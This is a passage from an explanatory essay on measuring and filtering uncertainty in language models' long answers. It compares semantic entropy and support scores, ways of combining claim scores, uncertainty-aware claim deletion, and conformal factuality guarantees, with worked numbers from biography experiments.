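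Token probabilities may explain part of the difference from Bouchard and colleagues' results. Zhang and colleagues used these probabilities to calculate semantic entropy, while Bouchard and colleagues only counted samples. For the three open models, the number of clusters alone correlated with accuracy at −0.20 to −0.26, and entropy over word sequences at −0.32 to −0.44. Semantic entropy correlated more strongly than either, which suggests that the clusters and the token probabilities each added information. The two studies also used different models and prompts.

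Bouchard and colleagues' version shows that some signal can remain without token probabilities. As in the LUQ experiments, the NLI model must have merged some long answers, and more often when they were accurate.

The subject's fame is a likely reason. Zhang and colleagues found that biographies of rarer subjects were less accurate and had higher uncertainty. A model that has learned little about someone may give a different profession or nationality each time, while its biographies of a famous person may differ only in minor details. An NLI model that detects the large conflicts but misses the small ones would put the famous person's biographies in fewer clusters. Missing the small conflicts would make semantic entropy more useful, because a perfect test would put nearly every biography in its own cluster.

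If this explanation is right, semantic entropy on long texts may mostly distinguish famous subjects from obscure ones, which a count of page views could do with less computation. Calculating the correlation separately for people of similar fame would show how much signal remains.

The science and geography results indirectly test whether the scores depend on fame, because Bouchard and colleagues chose the topics with the longest Wikipedia articles and so excluded obscure ones. A narrower range of subjects should weaken any score that depends on fame. In a simple linear model, halving the spread of the scores would lower the correlation for semantic entropy from 0.37 to 0.20 and the one for support from 0.67 to 0.41. The actual mean correlations fell further, to 0.05 and 0.27, so either the spread narrowed by more than half or other differences, such as the more open prompts, also mattered.

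### Average, product or minimum

Bouchard and colleagues tried four ways of combining claim scores, and the simple average did best overall. The geometric mean (the k-th root of the product of the k scores) and an average that weights claims by rank each had a higher correlation in roughly a fifth of the combinations of model and score. Taking the minimum lowered the correlation by 0.10 to 0.17 on average.

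The test favours the average because it measures success by the share of correct claims, and the average estimates that share. The minimum is meant to find answers with at least one seriously doubtful claim. Bouchard and colleagues suggest that it may still be better for high-risk uses, where catching any unsupported claim matters more than estimating overall accuracy.

However, the minimum becomes less informative as answers get longer. Suppose a true claim has a 5% chance of receiving almost no support because the other samples happen to omit it. If this happens independently for each claim, 72% of perfectly accurate answers with 25 claims would have a minimum near zero, as would 92% of those with 50 claims. Most long answers would then have nearly the same score, much as they do when semantic entropy saturates.

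These biographies would also make a poor test of whether a score can predict if an answer contains any false claims, because that test needs answers that are often entirely correct. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about 22 claims per biography, and 72% of them were correct. If errors were independent, fewer than one biography in a thousand would have no errors. Errors probably occur together, so the true share is likely higher.

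### Removing the doubtful claims

A program can delete an answer's doubtful claims instead of refusing the whole answer. Jiang and colleagues call this uncertainty-aware decoding. They extract claims from several samples, keep those whose uncertainty is below a cut-off, and have a language model combine them into a coherent paragraph.

Bouchard and colleagues measured how much this filtering raises accuracy. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, dropping the half of the claims with the lowest scores raised the share of correct claims from 0.72 to about 0.90. For every 100 original claims, this means approximately:

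| Claims | True | False | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Removed | 27 | 23 | 50 |
| Original answer | 72 | 28 | 100 |

The filter removes about 82% of the false claims, but also 38% of the true ones. More than half of the claims it deletes are true. These figures apply to the list of remaining claims before a model turns it into prose, a step that could introduce new errors.

Deletion therefore trades completeness for accuracy. Jiang and colleagues count an empty answer as fully factual but give it zero for informativeness, which they measure as the number of true claims in an answer. They tested their method on GPT-3.5 answers about 180 people. They pooled claims from several samples so they could replace doubtful claims with better-supported ones, and the resulting answers were up to 18% more factual than ordinary answers with the same number of claims. Using claims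 from only one sample gave higher peak accuracy but worked less well for longer answers.

An accuracy of 90% per claim still leaves many answers with an error. A biography with 11 remaining claims would be entirely correct only 31% of the time if errors were independent. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024), Mohri and Hashimoto choose the cut-off to limit the chance of any error instead:

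P(the filtered answer contains a false claim) ≤ α

The method sets a cut-off for claim confidence scores using a set of answers whose claims people have already checked. For each answer, it finds the highest score that any false claim received. With 99 such answers and α = 0.1, it sorts the 99 values from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as the cut-off. It then keeps only the claims in a new answer that score above the cut-off. If the new answer comes from the same kind of requests as the checked ones, the chance that any false claim gets through is at most α, or 10%.

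The method doesn't require errors to be independent, because each checked answer contributes one value even if its errors are related. But the guarantee holds only on average over requests. Answers about obscure people could contain errors more than 10% of the time if answers about famous people contained them less often. An empty answer also satisfies the guarantee, so *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) judges filtered answers by how many claims they keep.

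The score determines which true claims a filter removes. Support is higher for facts that a model repeats often, so filtering by support tends to remove the less familiar details. For the model that knows 40 facts about a chemist and states ten at random, a cut-off of 0.5 would delete most of the claims even though all are true.

Deleting one claim can also remove context that the remaining claims need. If a biography says that a chemist discovered a compound and won a prize for the discovery, removing the first claim leaves the second unexplained. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

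Filtering also hides the model's uncertainty from the reader. Bouchard and colleagues warn that a filtered answer sounds more confident, which could lead people to trust the errors it still contains. Averaging the remaining claims' scores has a similar problem, because an answer that keeps two of its 25 claims can score as highly as one that keeps 24. Their software therefore reports the original answer, the score of every claim, which claims it removed, and the overall confidence before and after filtering.
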